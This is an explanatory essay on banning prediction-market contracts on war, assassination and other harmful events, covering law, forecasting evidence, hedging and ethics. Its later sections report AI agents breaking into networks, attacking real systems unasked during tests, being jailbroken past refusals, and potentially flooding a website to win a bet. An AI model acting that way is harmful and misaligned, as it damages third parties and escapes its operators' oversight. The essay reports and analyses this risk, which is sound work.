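The most likely challengers to the new rule are the states, 44 of which told the CFTC in July that it had no authority for the proposal. They would have to show that the rule injures them, perhaps by weakening their gambling laws, and that it conflicts with the statute or rests on poor reasoning. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute. The Ninth Circuit cited that decision when it rejected the CFTC's readings of its 2011 rule and of the word "gaming".

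The rule's central idea about harmful events would probably survive such a challenge. Judge Kenneth Lee of the Ninth Circuit, who joined the ruling against Kalshi, wrote separately that the Special Rule appears to leave the agency a choice even about gaming. The states' strongest objections are to the treatment of sports. The June proposal said that if a court struck down one part of the rule, the rest should stand, so a court could reject the provisions on gaming and keep those on war.

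If a court rejected the whole rule and the 2011 text returned, the Ninth Circuit's reading of that text would bring back an automatic ban on listing contracts about war, terrorism and assassination, at least in the western states it covers. States that sued to stop sports betting could therefore end up with a much stricter rule on harmful events than the one they challenged.

If courts upheld the rule because the statute permits case-by-case review, a later commission could still try to ban whole subjects in advance, but if they held that the statute requires such review, only Congress could authorize a ban of that kind. The CFTC apparently considered the question open, since in June it asked for comments on a reading of the statute that would let it reject a type of contract before any exchange listed one.

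An exchange could also sue over a refusal, as Kalshi did in 2023. For a contract on an airstrike or an assassination, Cobb's reading of "involve" would give the exchange little to dispute, so the court would have to decide the question Cobb left open, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The agency would have to explain why it is and point to evidence. The exchange could reply that nobody is known to have killed anyone to win an event contract. That argument deserves some weight, but it would probably fail because courts let agencies act on reasonable predictions, and requiring proof would prevent the CFTC from acting until after a murder.

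The CFTC is more likely to lose because of a badly written order. If it refused a war contract only because no business would hedge with it, the exchange could point out that the agency dropped that test in June. An order that identified who could cause the event, how much they could win and how little it would cost them to cause it would be much easier to defend.

Lawsuits often outlast these contracts. Cobb ruled almost a year after the CFTC's 2023 order, while many contracts on military strikes expire within weeks. An exchange that won its case would usually gain only the right to list later contracts, because the one the agency refused would have expired. Delay can also help the exchange. In 2024 the appeals court let election trading begin during the appeal because the agency could not show irreparable harm. The CFTC would have a much stronger argument against a contract on a named person's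 death, since a later ruling in its favor could not undo a killing.

CFTC inaction would be the hardest outcome to challenge in court. If the agency let its review of a war contract expire, a court would have no order to review, and federal judges seldom force agencies to take enforcement action. The 2011 duty to end each review with an order gave opponents something specific to ask a court to enforce, but the new rule drops that duty. Although an exchange can challenge the CFTC's refusal of a contract, a person whose death is the subject of one may have no decision to challenge.

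## What would be lost if these contracts were banned?

If the CFTC refuses a contract on a war, the public loses the forecast its price would have provided, and businesses lose a way to hedge against the war. With a good estimate of the chance of an attack, an embassy could send families home early and a shipping company could change its routes. In 2001 the US Defense Department began funding research into whether markets could produce such estimates.

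### The Policy Analysis Market

The money came from DARPA, the department's agency for speculative research. Robin Hanson, the economist who argued that sabotage for profit is rare, helped design the best-known project, the Policy Analysis Market. As Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, it would have covered eight countries in the Middle East. Traders would have predicted each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth for each quarter, along with American military activity and financial involvement there. Other contracts would have covered American military casualties, Western casualties from terrorism, world trade and US GDP.

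The designers cared most about combinations of events. A trader could have bet on how unstable Saudi Arabia would become if American troops left, and on what that would do to oil prices. Suppose the prices implied a 30% chance of serious unrest if the troops left and 20% if they stayed. An official could infer that leaving would raise the risk. That inference could be wrong, because traders might expect Washington to withdraw precisely when it saw trouble coming. Even so, the comparison would be more useful to an official deciding whether to withdraw than a single forecast of unrest.

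The bets were too small for any trader to have won enough to pay for an attack. The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidize an automated market maker, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. It planned to start on September 1, 2003, with 100 testers who would each receive $100, and to open to the public the following January. Reason (2003) reported a much larger plan, with 10,000 traders by October at a cost of $8 million. Hanson says that the program's manager had asked for another $8 million but never received it.

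On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan complained that the Pentagon planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. They called the plan a "terror market", according to the Independent Institute. The next morning the secretary of defense canceled the whole program. Hanson says that nobody from Congress had asked whether the charge was true, or whether the project could drop its most offensive parts. John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office oversaw the research, also lost his Pentagon job over the affair, according to CNN Money (2003).

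Hanson calls the senators' charge false. In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), he said the intent was "to focus on big, aggregate [events] in the Middle East". But the project's website had invited the charge. A sample screen listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The site also asked visitors to suggest topics, which it speculated might include terrorist attacks and assassinations, according to Science News. A week after the cancellation, the blogger Daniel complained in *Hayekian markets reconsidered* (2003) that nobody seemed to know whether the market would have been open to the public or would have traded "assassination futures".

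According to *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005), a post on an investor's blog, Hanson later defended the idea the senators had criticized, arguing that markets might help predict specific features of terrorist attacks. Peter wrote that it would be far more useful to bet on how changes in the Homeland Security budget would affect the harm from terrorism.

The Nobel laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz thought the idea absurd. In *Terrorism*, Stiglitz (2003) doubted that ordinary traders knew anything about planned attacks, and suggested that the government should investigate any who did. He argued that if trading were anonymous, a few people could manipulate the price and create false alarm or false security, but if it were not, anyone who knew about terrorism would be afraid to trade. He also asked, if the idea was so good, "why haven't the markets created it on their own?"

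The Policy Analysis Market never opened, so it could not show whether markets on wars and attacks forecast accurately. Polymarket now has years of prices on such events, which can be used to test this.

### How well do prices predict violence?

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, identified 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts that had settled Polymarket contracts. One day before each event was first publicly reported, contracts were trading on 193 of the 208, and 109 of these, or 56%, cost at least 50 cents. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates are known in advance, the figure was 100%. Violence was harder to foresee than diplomacy. The median price one day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes.

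But a low price is not necessarily a mistake. If traders priced 100 possible strikes at 32 cents each and 32 of them happened, the prices would be accurate, yet all 32 strikes would count as missed. Fan and colleagues looked only at events that happened, so their 56% shows how often someone who waited for a 50-cent price would have had a day's warning.

The prices of these contracts were much better at showing whether an event would happen than when. A week before the US struck Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and a contract on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders expected a strike, but not that week, and by the day before it happened the February contract had fallen to 7 cents. Across 282 questions with several deadlines, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing.

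Even so, the prices were useful as warnings. Fan and colleagues combined the prices for all the deadlines on a question to estimate the chance of the event within seven days. When they set the alarm threshold low enough to catch half the events, 26.5% of the alarms came true, about seven times the 3.9% expected from alarms on random days. An embassy deciding whether to send families home might accept alarms that are false nearly three times in four, but a city deciding whether to evacuate could not.

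These prices also need correcting before they can be used as probabilities. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices on political questions sit too close to 50 cents. A political contract that cost 70 cents a week before settlement corresponded to a probability of about 83%. The same correction turns a price of 10 cents into a probability of about 2%. Le did not separate wars from other politics, so the correction may differ for wars, but the pattern suggests that prices exaggerate the risk of unlikely disasters.

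Even a rough forecast can be useful. Fan and colleagues note that economists estimated the economic consequences of a war in Iraq using contracts on whether Saddam Hussein would be removed by each of several deadlines. This kind of estimate requires a probability of war that changes from day to day, which contracts provide.

### Could people forecast as well without betting?

A ban would sacrifice only the accuracy that these markets add over the best alternative forecasts. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events in a geopolitical tournament. The market prices beat a simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams of up to 15 people did best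 when the researchers used an algorithm to combine their forecasts that accounted for each person's record.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues asked traders to state their own probability estimate each time they traded. When an algorithm combined these estimates, they were at least as accurate as the market prices.

Markets can do worse than ordinary methods outside geopolitics too. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) tried to improve the main combined forecast of US flu hospitalizations by adding Polymarket's prices. The best mixture gave the prices no weight.

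Neither tournament study tested the last hours before an attack, when a market with millions of dollars in it may have an advantage. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the share of events priced at 50 cents or more rose from 56% a day before the first report to 78% one minute before. Some of that rise may come from earlier reports that the researchers missed, and some from people trading on secrets. For questions about the coming months, a ban would probably reduce accuracy only slightly if somebody kept paying for careful forecasting without bets. The late warnings would be harder to replace, but when they come from leaks, the market gets them by rewarding people for breaking the law.

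### Who would hedge a war?

Insurance already covers much of the physical damage. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires American insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism. If a year's attacks cost the industry more than $200 million, the federal government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, but shipowners, airlines and some companies with buildings abroad buy separate war-risk cover.

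Losses without physical damage are harder to insure, because policies for lost business usually pay only after such damage. A hotel in Jordan, for example, can lose a season's bookings to a war across the border without any damage to the building. If the hotel expected to lose $200,000, it could buy 200,000 contracts on the war at 10 cents each, for $20,000. If war broke out, it would collect $200,000 once the contracts settled, without having to prove its loss. Tour operators, small exporters and families who might have to flee could do the same.

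Stiglitz objected that such hedges would protect people with money and sophistication and leave everyone else exposed. That is a reason for governments to protect everyone else, but the hotel's hedge leaves nobody less protected than before.

The price is a more serious problem. If the event behind a 10-cent contract really has a 2% chance of happening, the hotel pays $20,000 for cover that pays back $4,000 on average. Insurance also costs more than it pays back on average, but a hotel would struggle to justify paying five times the average payout.

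The hotel also needs someone to sell it 200,000 contracts. A market large enough for a few such hotels could also supply the hypothetical attacker from earlier, who needed 437,500 contracts to break even. That is a serious danger for contracts on bombings, which one person can carry out, but much less of one for contracts on wars between states. Assassination contracts are as dangerous as bombing contracts but would help hardly any hedgers, because few businesses would lose a predictable sum from the death of one named person.

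### Secrets and false signals

In its June proposal, the CFTC argued that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war have "very little informational value" because the people who know about such events are mostly soldiers and officials who cannot legally trade on what they know. The agency added that anyone else who uncovers a plot, such as a private expert on terrorism, should warn the authorities instead of betting on it.

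This argument is persuasive for a contract on where a military attack will occur, the CFTC's own example. Outsiders have little information about that, so the price reflects either guesses or leaked information. The argument is much less persuasive for a contract on whether two countries will be at war by the end of the year, because outsiders can make an informed estimate from public evidence such as troop movements, speeches and evacuation orders. Even so, the June proposal put both kinds of contract in one category.

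The CFTC also feared that people planning an attack could buy No contracts to make it look unlikely. Suppose a Yes contract on an attack in a particular city this month costs 20 cents, and the attackers buy No until the price of Yes falls to 5 cents. If that takes 10,000 contracts at an average of 88 cents, they lose $8,800 when the attack succeeds. A group that can carry out a large attack can probably afford that. Hanson said in 2003 that bad people might pay "to spoil the information in the market", according to a press article that congeries reposted as *All bets are off at the Pentagon*.

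The trick works only if the price would otherwise have given a warning, the authorities rely on it, and no better-informed trader pushes it back. The first condition often fails. Among the contracts that Fan and colleagues studied, those with deadlines within a day after the event had a median price of 10 cents the day before it, so an attacker would usually have had little warning to erase. Reliance by the authorities could become more common. Fan and colleagues cite an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin that proposed using Polymarket's odds as leading indicators of security threats. An attacker would gain more from manipulating the odds if more officers followed that advice. Stiglitz's worry about anonymous manipulation is therefore strongest for a thinly traded contract on a specific attack, when officials watch the contract's price closely.

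The price of a contract on a specific attack is hard to use as a warning, even when someone in the market knows the truth. An attacker who buys Yes beforehand may make money, but the purchase raises the price and may alert the target. An attacker can hide the plan by buying No instead, but loses money on that trade if the attack succeeds. A guard who sees the price move cannot tell which kind of attacker is trading, or whether the trader is an attacker at all.

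### Is it wrong to profit from a death?

Many people would object to these contracts even if every price were accurate and nobody ever caused harm to win a bet. Someone who has bet on a leader's assassination has a reason to hope for it. The leader also has to live with a public price on their death, which could be frightening even if no killer is tempted. The June proposal treated profit from a possible assassination as contrary to the public interest in itself. The Policy Analysis Market would have limited bets to a few tens of dollars, so concern about the size of the rewards could hardly explain the outrage over it in 2003.

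Defenders of the contracts often reply that life insurance also pays out on a death. But the law generally requires the buyer to have an insurable interest, meaning that the buyer would suffer a real loss from the death, as a family does when it loses a parent's income. The British Parliament imposed that requirement in 1774, when people were buying policies on strangers' lives as a form of gambling. The comparison therefore supports letting the hotel hedge against war, but it counts against letting a stranger bet on a president's death.

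The law is not entirely consistent, however. In the United States, a terminally ill person can sell a life insurance policy to an investor, who then earns more the sooner the seller dies. If that is acceptable, profiting from someone's death cannot always be wrong. But the seller consents and receives money to live on, while the subject of an assassination contract does neither.

Shares in weapons makers can also rise when a war starts, but a shareholder owns part of a business that sells weapons in peacetime too, and those weapons may help deter wars as well as being used in them. A Yes contract on a war pays only if the war happens. Oil futures are more like that contract, because someone who expects a war can buy them purely as a bet. Most people tolerate that bet, probably because the same market helps airlines and refiners plan. People also accept that doctors and undertakers earn money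 from illness and death, because their work is useful.

If usefulness makes such profits acceptable, the moral objection is much stronger against a contract on whether a named leader will be killed this month than against one on a regional war, which might protect a hotel from losses and inform the public. Buyers of No on the killing would profit if the leader survived, and there is nothing shameful in hoping for that, but they can bet only if someone else stands to gain from the leader's death.

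## Can AI agents cause the events that people bet on?

AI agents can already do some of what it takes to profit from a harmful event. They can place bets with real money, and in 2026 they took over well-defended test networks without human help and broke into real companies. There is much less evidence that they can arrange physical harm, and no investigator appears to have caught an agent causing an event to win a bet on it.

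### Agents as traders

In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its customers could let AI agents trade event contracts directly, through a partnership with Kalshi. The agents can also use contract prices to inform customers' other investments, according to Grigera Naón's *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026).

It is unclear what share of trades AI agents already make. A blockchain shows which wallet made each trade, but not whether a person or a program controls the wallet. Analysts can guess from how often a wallet trades, since people don't trade every few seconds all night, but an agent that makes two trades a day looks the same as a person.

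Agents have traded badly in tests. For *Prediction Arena* (2026), researchers gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi without human help. The models could search the web, buy either side of a contract and keep notes between sessions. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that after 57 days all six had lost between 16% and 31% of their stakes.

Some of these losses may come from reckless bet sizes rather than poor forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* describes an agent that ran on a live Polymarket account. Its language model makes the forecasts, while fixed rules that the model cannot override choose the trades and limit their size. Without a trial of both designs on the same markets, though, bet size is only a plausible explanation. Newer models may also trade better than those in *Prediction Arena*, which dates from April 2026.

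Poor forecasting would not stop an attacker, who only has to buy contracts and then cause the event. All six agents could buy contracts, and even their $10,000 was 84 times what the suspected Paris weather trader staked. In a separate Polymarket trial in *Prediction Arena*, agents also searched the whole platform for contracts worth trading. An attacker would need a similar search to find a contract with plenty of money in it and an outcome that one agent could decide.

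In these cases, people supplied the agents' money. On an offshore platform, an agent that controlled a wallet would not need to give a name, but someone would still have to fund the wallet.

### Taking over a test network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

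By December AISI was reporting on a much harder test, its Zero Energy range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

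Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would do so in all 12 runs about one time in 20. But the invented attacker in the earlier example, who had a 90% chance of causing an outage, no longer looks unrealistically skilled, at least at getting into a network. That attacker's costs were assumed to be $150,000, nearly 900 times the median cost of a run, but the cost of a run covers only usage fees. A real attacker would also have to prepare, hide and find a model that will cooperate. AISI didn't face that last problem because it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

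OpenAI reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra from its own tests, rating it in *Path to Astra* (2026) as the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model at this threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke through the defenses of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

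The security firm Irregular was more cautious in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular concluded that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The results of the two evaluations may not conflict, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

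Irregular also measured evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The tests suggest that agents have improved much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. Evasion matters for betting because someone who wants to collect on a contract has to avoid discovery at least until the money is safe, while someone who breaks in to make a point may not mind being discovered.

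### Attacks on real targets

Criminals and spies already use these abilities. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026, in which attackers used or probably used AI. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, ran 67 semi-autonomously and ran 25 on its own. It carried out at least part of the attack itself in none of the 27 reports from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

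The quality of this evidence varies. The site rates the use of AI as confirmed in 146 cases, and two or more independent publishers reported only 57 cases. The site also counts only cases that people noticed and reported, so growing interest in AI probably explains part of the rise.

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first break-in that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The tools were fast but left obvious traces, which fits Irregular's middling score for evasion. In the same month Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical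 Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

Attacks can also be cheap, fast and aimed at many targets. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign that targeted more than 1,200 websites, and some of its successful intrusions cost about $50. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a Google analyst describes criminals who completed a mass campaign in six hours.

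These figures are less relevant to betting than they seem. In the campaign that Beinsure describes, the hackers breached roughly one target in twelve, and a thief can profit from whichever targets turn out to be weak. But a contract usually names its target, so someone who has bet on an intrusion at one particular bank gains nothing from breaking into other companies. A contract that paid if *any* large hospital suffered an intrusion this month would suit a mass attacker much better.

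One intrusion did reach a specific, technically sophisticated company. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' software (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, eSecurity Planet, 2026). *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026) reports that the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

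Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of internal information, but said they had not accessed source code, model weights or users' conversations. It also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, and that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity and blocked it the same day. Both agree that the agents got in, although Cathedral benefits if the breach seems serious and Anthropic benefits if it seems minor.

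Anthropic had no outage, so a contract on one would have paid nothing, but a contract on whether the company would confirm unauthorized access to its internal data by October 31 would have paid in full.

An agent that can breach a company's website might also be able to change a status page or published figure used to settle a contract. This is an inference from the number of websites agents have breached, since none of the attacks described here involved a bet.

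### From a break-in to an outage

A contract on a six-hour outage pays only if the network stays down for six hours while its staff try to restore it. Zero Energy tested whether a model could take over a network, but not whether it could keep the network down. An agent with full control of a network could presumably shut parts of it down, but the length of the outage would depend on backups, spare equipment and how quickly engineers noticed.

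Large outages also often happen without an attacker. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency all had serious technical failures within about a week. The FAA's failure grounded aircraft for hours. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The outages seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

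AI may still have contributed indirectly. As AI tools uncover more flaws, organizations rush to patch them, and a hurried patch can break something else. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching.

The clearest example of this indirect route came a month earlier. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and reported two critical flaws (The Next Web, October 2026). PHP's developers released fixes on October 21, but news of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

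People who had bet that a major website would go offline that week might therefore have won without any successful attack on it, depending on the contract's terms. Researchers who find a flaw, and anyone they tell, could know before other traders that defenders are about to take sites offline. A trader might even cause such shutdowns by publishing a real flaw, which is much less risky than attacking a site and may not always be a crime. There is no sign that anyone did this with PHP.

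### Incidents that agents cause by misbehaving

AI incidents, such as an agent attacking a system it was not meant to access, are probably the easiest harmful events for an agent to cause. The agent's own misconduct is the event, so it may not need to get past anyone's security.

AI agents have already caused events of this kind by accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI tests.

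Newer models may do this less often on their own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the tests measured what models do when nobody asks them to misbehave. Someone who held a contract on an AI incident could choose an older model, remove its restraints or instruct it to do something reckless. The contract's terms would determine how serious the incident had to be for it to pay out, and many incidents that newspapers report are minor.

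### Hiring people to act

An agent would normally need a person to carry out a killing, fire or robbery. An agent with money and a messaging account could probably hire someone for an ordinary errand, such as delivering a parcel, because people already arrange such errands online without meeting. Agents can also send people to places unintentionally. eSecurity Planet reported that a Meta AI agent had sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home without warning the seller.

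Paying someone to commit a crime is a much bigger step. There seems to be no good public test of whether an agent can recruit a stranger to hurt someone or damage property, and no documented case of an agent doing so to win a bet. Such a test would be hard to run ethically, so the lack of results is only weak reassurance. Crime reports may also omit the agent's role, because the person hired might never learn that the client was a program.

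Hanson's point that a saboteur risks exposure with each approach to a stranger applies here too. An agent makes these approaches easier, since it can write to thousands of people, but it does not make them safer. If 2% of strangers who receive a criminal offer report it to the police, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 recipients will do so. The messages and payments would also leave a record.

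An AI agent is more likely to hire people for small acts that look harmless. Someone might warm a weather sensor for a few dollars, thinking it was a prank and knowing nothing about a bet. That would be enough to change the outcome of a contract like the one in Paris, and the person hired would have little to report.

An agent could also do physical damage by taking control of machinery. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Real plants often have manual controls and separate safety equipment, so success in a simulation is weak evidence that an agent could wreck one. Still, the models that later solved Zero Energy are considerably better at hacking, and the Swiss cases show that agents can enter the networks of infrastructure operators.

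### What holds agents back

Refusals are the most direct obstacle. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of not being refused, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. The attempts are not independent, because OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. An attack also takes many steps, and the model or its monitors could stop it at any of them.

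These protections do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model whose weights were released in November matched a leading closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. This projection suggests that refusals by the leading companies' models mostly delay misuse.

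AI agents' unreliability on long tasks is less of an obstacle than it was. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy and never failed, whereas the agents in *Prediction Arena* lost money over 57 days. The models were of different ages, but the difference between the tasks probably matters too. An agent breaking into a network learns within minutes whether a step worked, while a trader may wait days to learn whether a forecast was right, and even then the result may be partly luck. Causing an outage is more like breaking into a network, while organizing several people over weeks is more like trading. People also still supervise much of this work. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters".

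Defenders have the same tools and can search their own code for flaws before an attacker does. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly because refusals had interfered with legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and attackers seem to be getting faster. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026.

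### Event by event

The table separates what tests and real cases have shown from what an agent could probably do today if its operator wanted to win a bet.

| Event | Evidence so far | What an agent could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Agents attacked real systems during tests, unasked | Cause one alone |
| Intrusion or data leak at a company | Many real cases, including Anthropic | Cause one alone at many companies, less reliably at a chosen one |
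| False online data that settles a contract | Agents have breached many websites, but none of the cases above involved a bet | Alter a poorly protected source |
| Outage lasting hours at a named network | Takeovers of simulated networks, breaches of real infrastructure operators | Possibly cause one, with no public test of how long it would last |
| Damage to industrial machinery | 3 successes in 10 on a simulated control system | Perhaps, at a weakly protected site |
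| Fire, robbery or killing | No documented case | Only by recruiting a person, with a high risk of exposure |
| War or military strike | None | Almost certainly not |

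## Do capable agents make the case for a ban stronger?

Capable agents strengthen the case against contracts on events that one agent could cause over the internet, but the lower cost of attacks matters less than one might expect. The hypothetical attacker from earlier, who buys 500,000 contracts at 10 cents each and succeeds 90% of the time, already makes an average profit of $50,000 after $150,000 in attack costs and a $200,000 expected penalty. If an AI agent cuts the cost of the attack to $10,000, the average profit rises to $190,000.

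Few harmful-event contracts have sellers for 500,000 contracts at that price, though. An attacker who can buy only 25,000 makes a trading gain of $20,000 and still loses $190,000 on average. Even a free attack would lose $180,000, because the expected penalty hasn't changed. If the penalty also falls, to $5,000, the same small position earns $5,000. The number of contracts needed to break even shows how the two costs combine:

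| Cost of the attack | Expected penalty | Contracts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $200,000 | 437,500 |
| $10,000 | $200,000 | 262,500 |
| $150,000 | $5,000 | 193,750 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 18,750 |

How easily investigators can trace an attack therefore matters as much as its price. Suppose prison and lost income would cost the attacker the equivalent of $2 million. An expected penalty of $200,000 then corresponds to a 1 in 10 chance of punishment, and an expected penalty of $5,000 to a 1 in 400 chance.

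Agents have probably lowered the cost of an attack much more than the attacker's risk of being caught, since in tests they have improved much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. That risk also depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model can log an attacker's requests and give them to the police, but no company has that log when the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer. An agent can also lower the risk by replacing accomplices, who might confess.

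### Many attempts and many small markets

The formula describes one attempt at one event, but an agent that is cheap to run can keep trying. A single attempt with a 20% chance of success is barely profitable at a price of 10 cents, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Real attempts on one target are not independent, since one patch can block them all and each failure may alert the defenders.

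Attackers might do better by breaking into many companies first, then buying contracts on any they had breached. In the campaign against more than 1,200 websites, hackers got into roughly 100. If an exchange had listed an outage contract on one of those, the hackers could have bought it with good reason to expect that they could cause the outage. Such a match becomes more likely as exchanges list more contracts.

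Small markets could then be worth attacking as a group. A hundred attacks averaging $5,000 each would bring in $500,000, and one failure would hardly matter. But if each attack carried a 1 in 400 risk of getting caught, someone who carried out 100 would have about a 22% chance of being caught at least once, and investigators who connected a few attacks might uncover the rest.

Sellers would also raise their prices if they expected attacks. Suppose an outage has a 6% chance of happening without an attack, and sellers come to believe that one large buyer in five plans to cause it, with a 90% chance of success. They would then want about 23 cents per contract, and the attacker's profit on 25,000 contracts would fall from $5,000 to about $1,800. Honest hedgers would have to pay the higher price too.

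The formula also treats the chance of getting caught as fixed, although a large bet attracts attention, as Van Dyke's did. To attract less, an agent could divide 25,000 contracts among 50 accounts that each stake $50 and collect $500. It would still need sellers for all 25,000, and analysts can sometimes link accounts, as Bubblemaps did with nine on Polymarket. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that registered exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, so the attacker would probably need 50 real or stolen names on those exchanges.

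The CFTC's staff already use a test that resembles the formula. In March 2026 they advised exchanges to consider whether an outcome is broad enough that no single actor could change the settlement "without material cost or substantial risk of detection". Cline (2026), a lawyer at an AI company, argues in a letter to the agency that agents have made this advice inadequate, because many agents that had independently learned similar aggressive strategies could together distort a price that none of them could move alone. Such a distortion would mislead people who rely on the price, but it wouldn't cause an outage.

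Breadth also protects a contract less when each act is cheap, a weakness that matters more for harmful events. It helps when each act is costly, as burglary is, but would do much less for a contract on how many hospital websites go offline in a month. Some intrusions by agents have cost about $50, so 100 extra ones might cost only $5,000.

### When nobody asked for the harm

In all these examples, a person chooses the event and directs an agent to cause it. In undirected manipulation, a person tells an agent only to make money, or trains it to forecast well, and the agent finds that influencing the event is easier than predicting it. For example, an agent told to turn $1,000 into as much money as possible might hold contracts that pay if a small website goes offline by Friday. With ordinary internet access, it could try to flood the site with requests.

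*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) lists four ways to profit from an event contract. A trader can forecast better than others, trade on secret information, move the price and sell before it recovers, or influence the event or its settlement. An instruction to make money permits all four unless someone rules some out. Protecting against one may do nothing about another. Even if the price is harder to manipulate, a trader still has a reason to bribe someone who can affect the event.

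### Predictors that change what they predict

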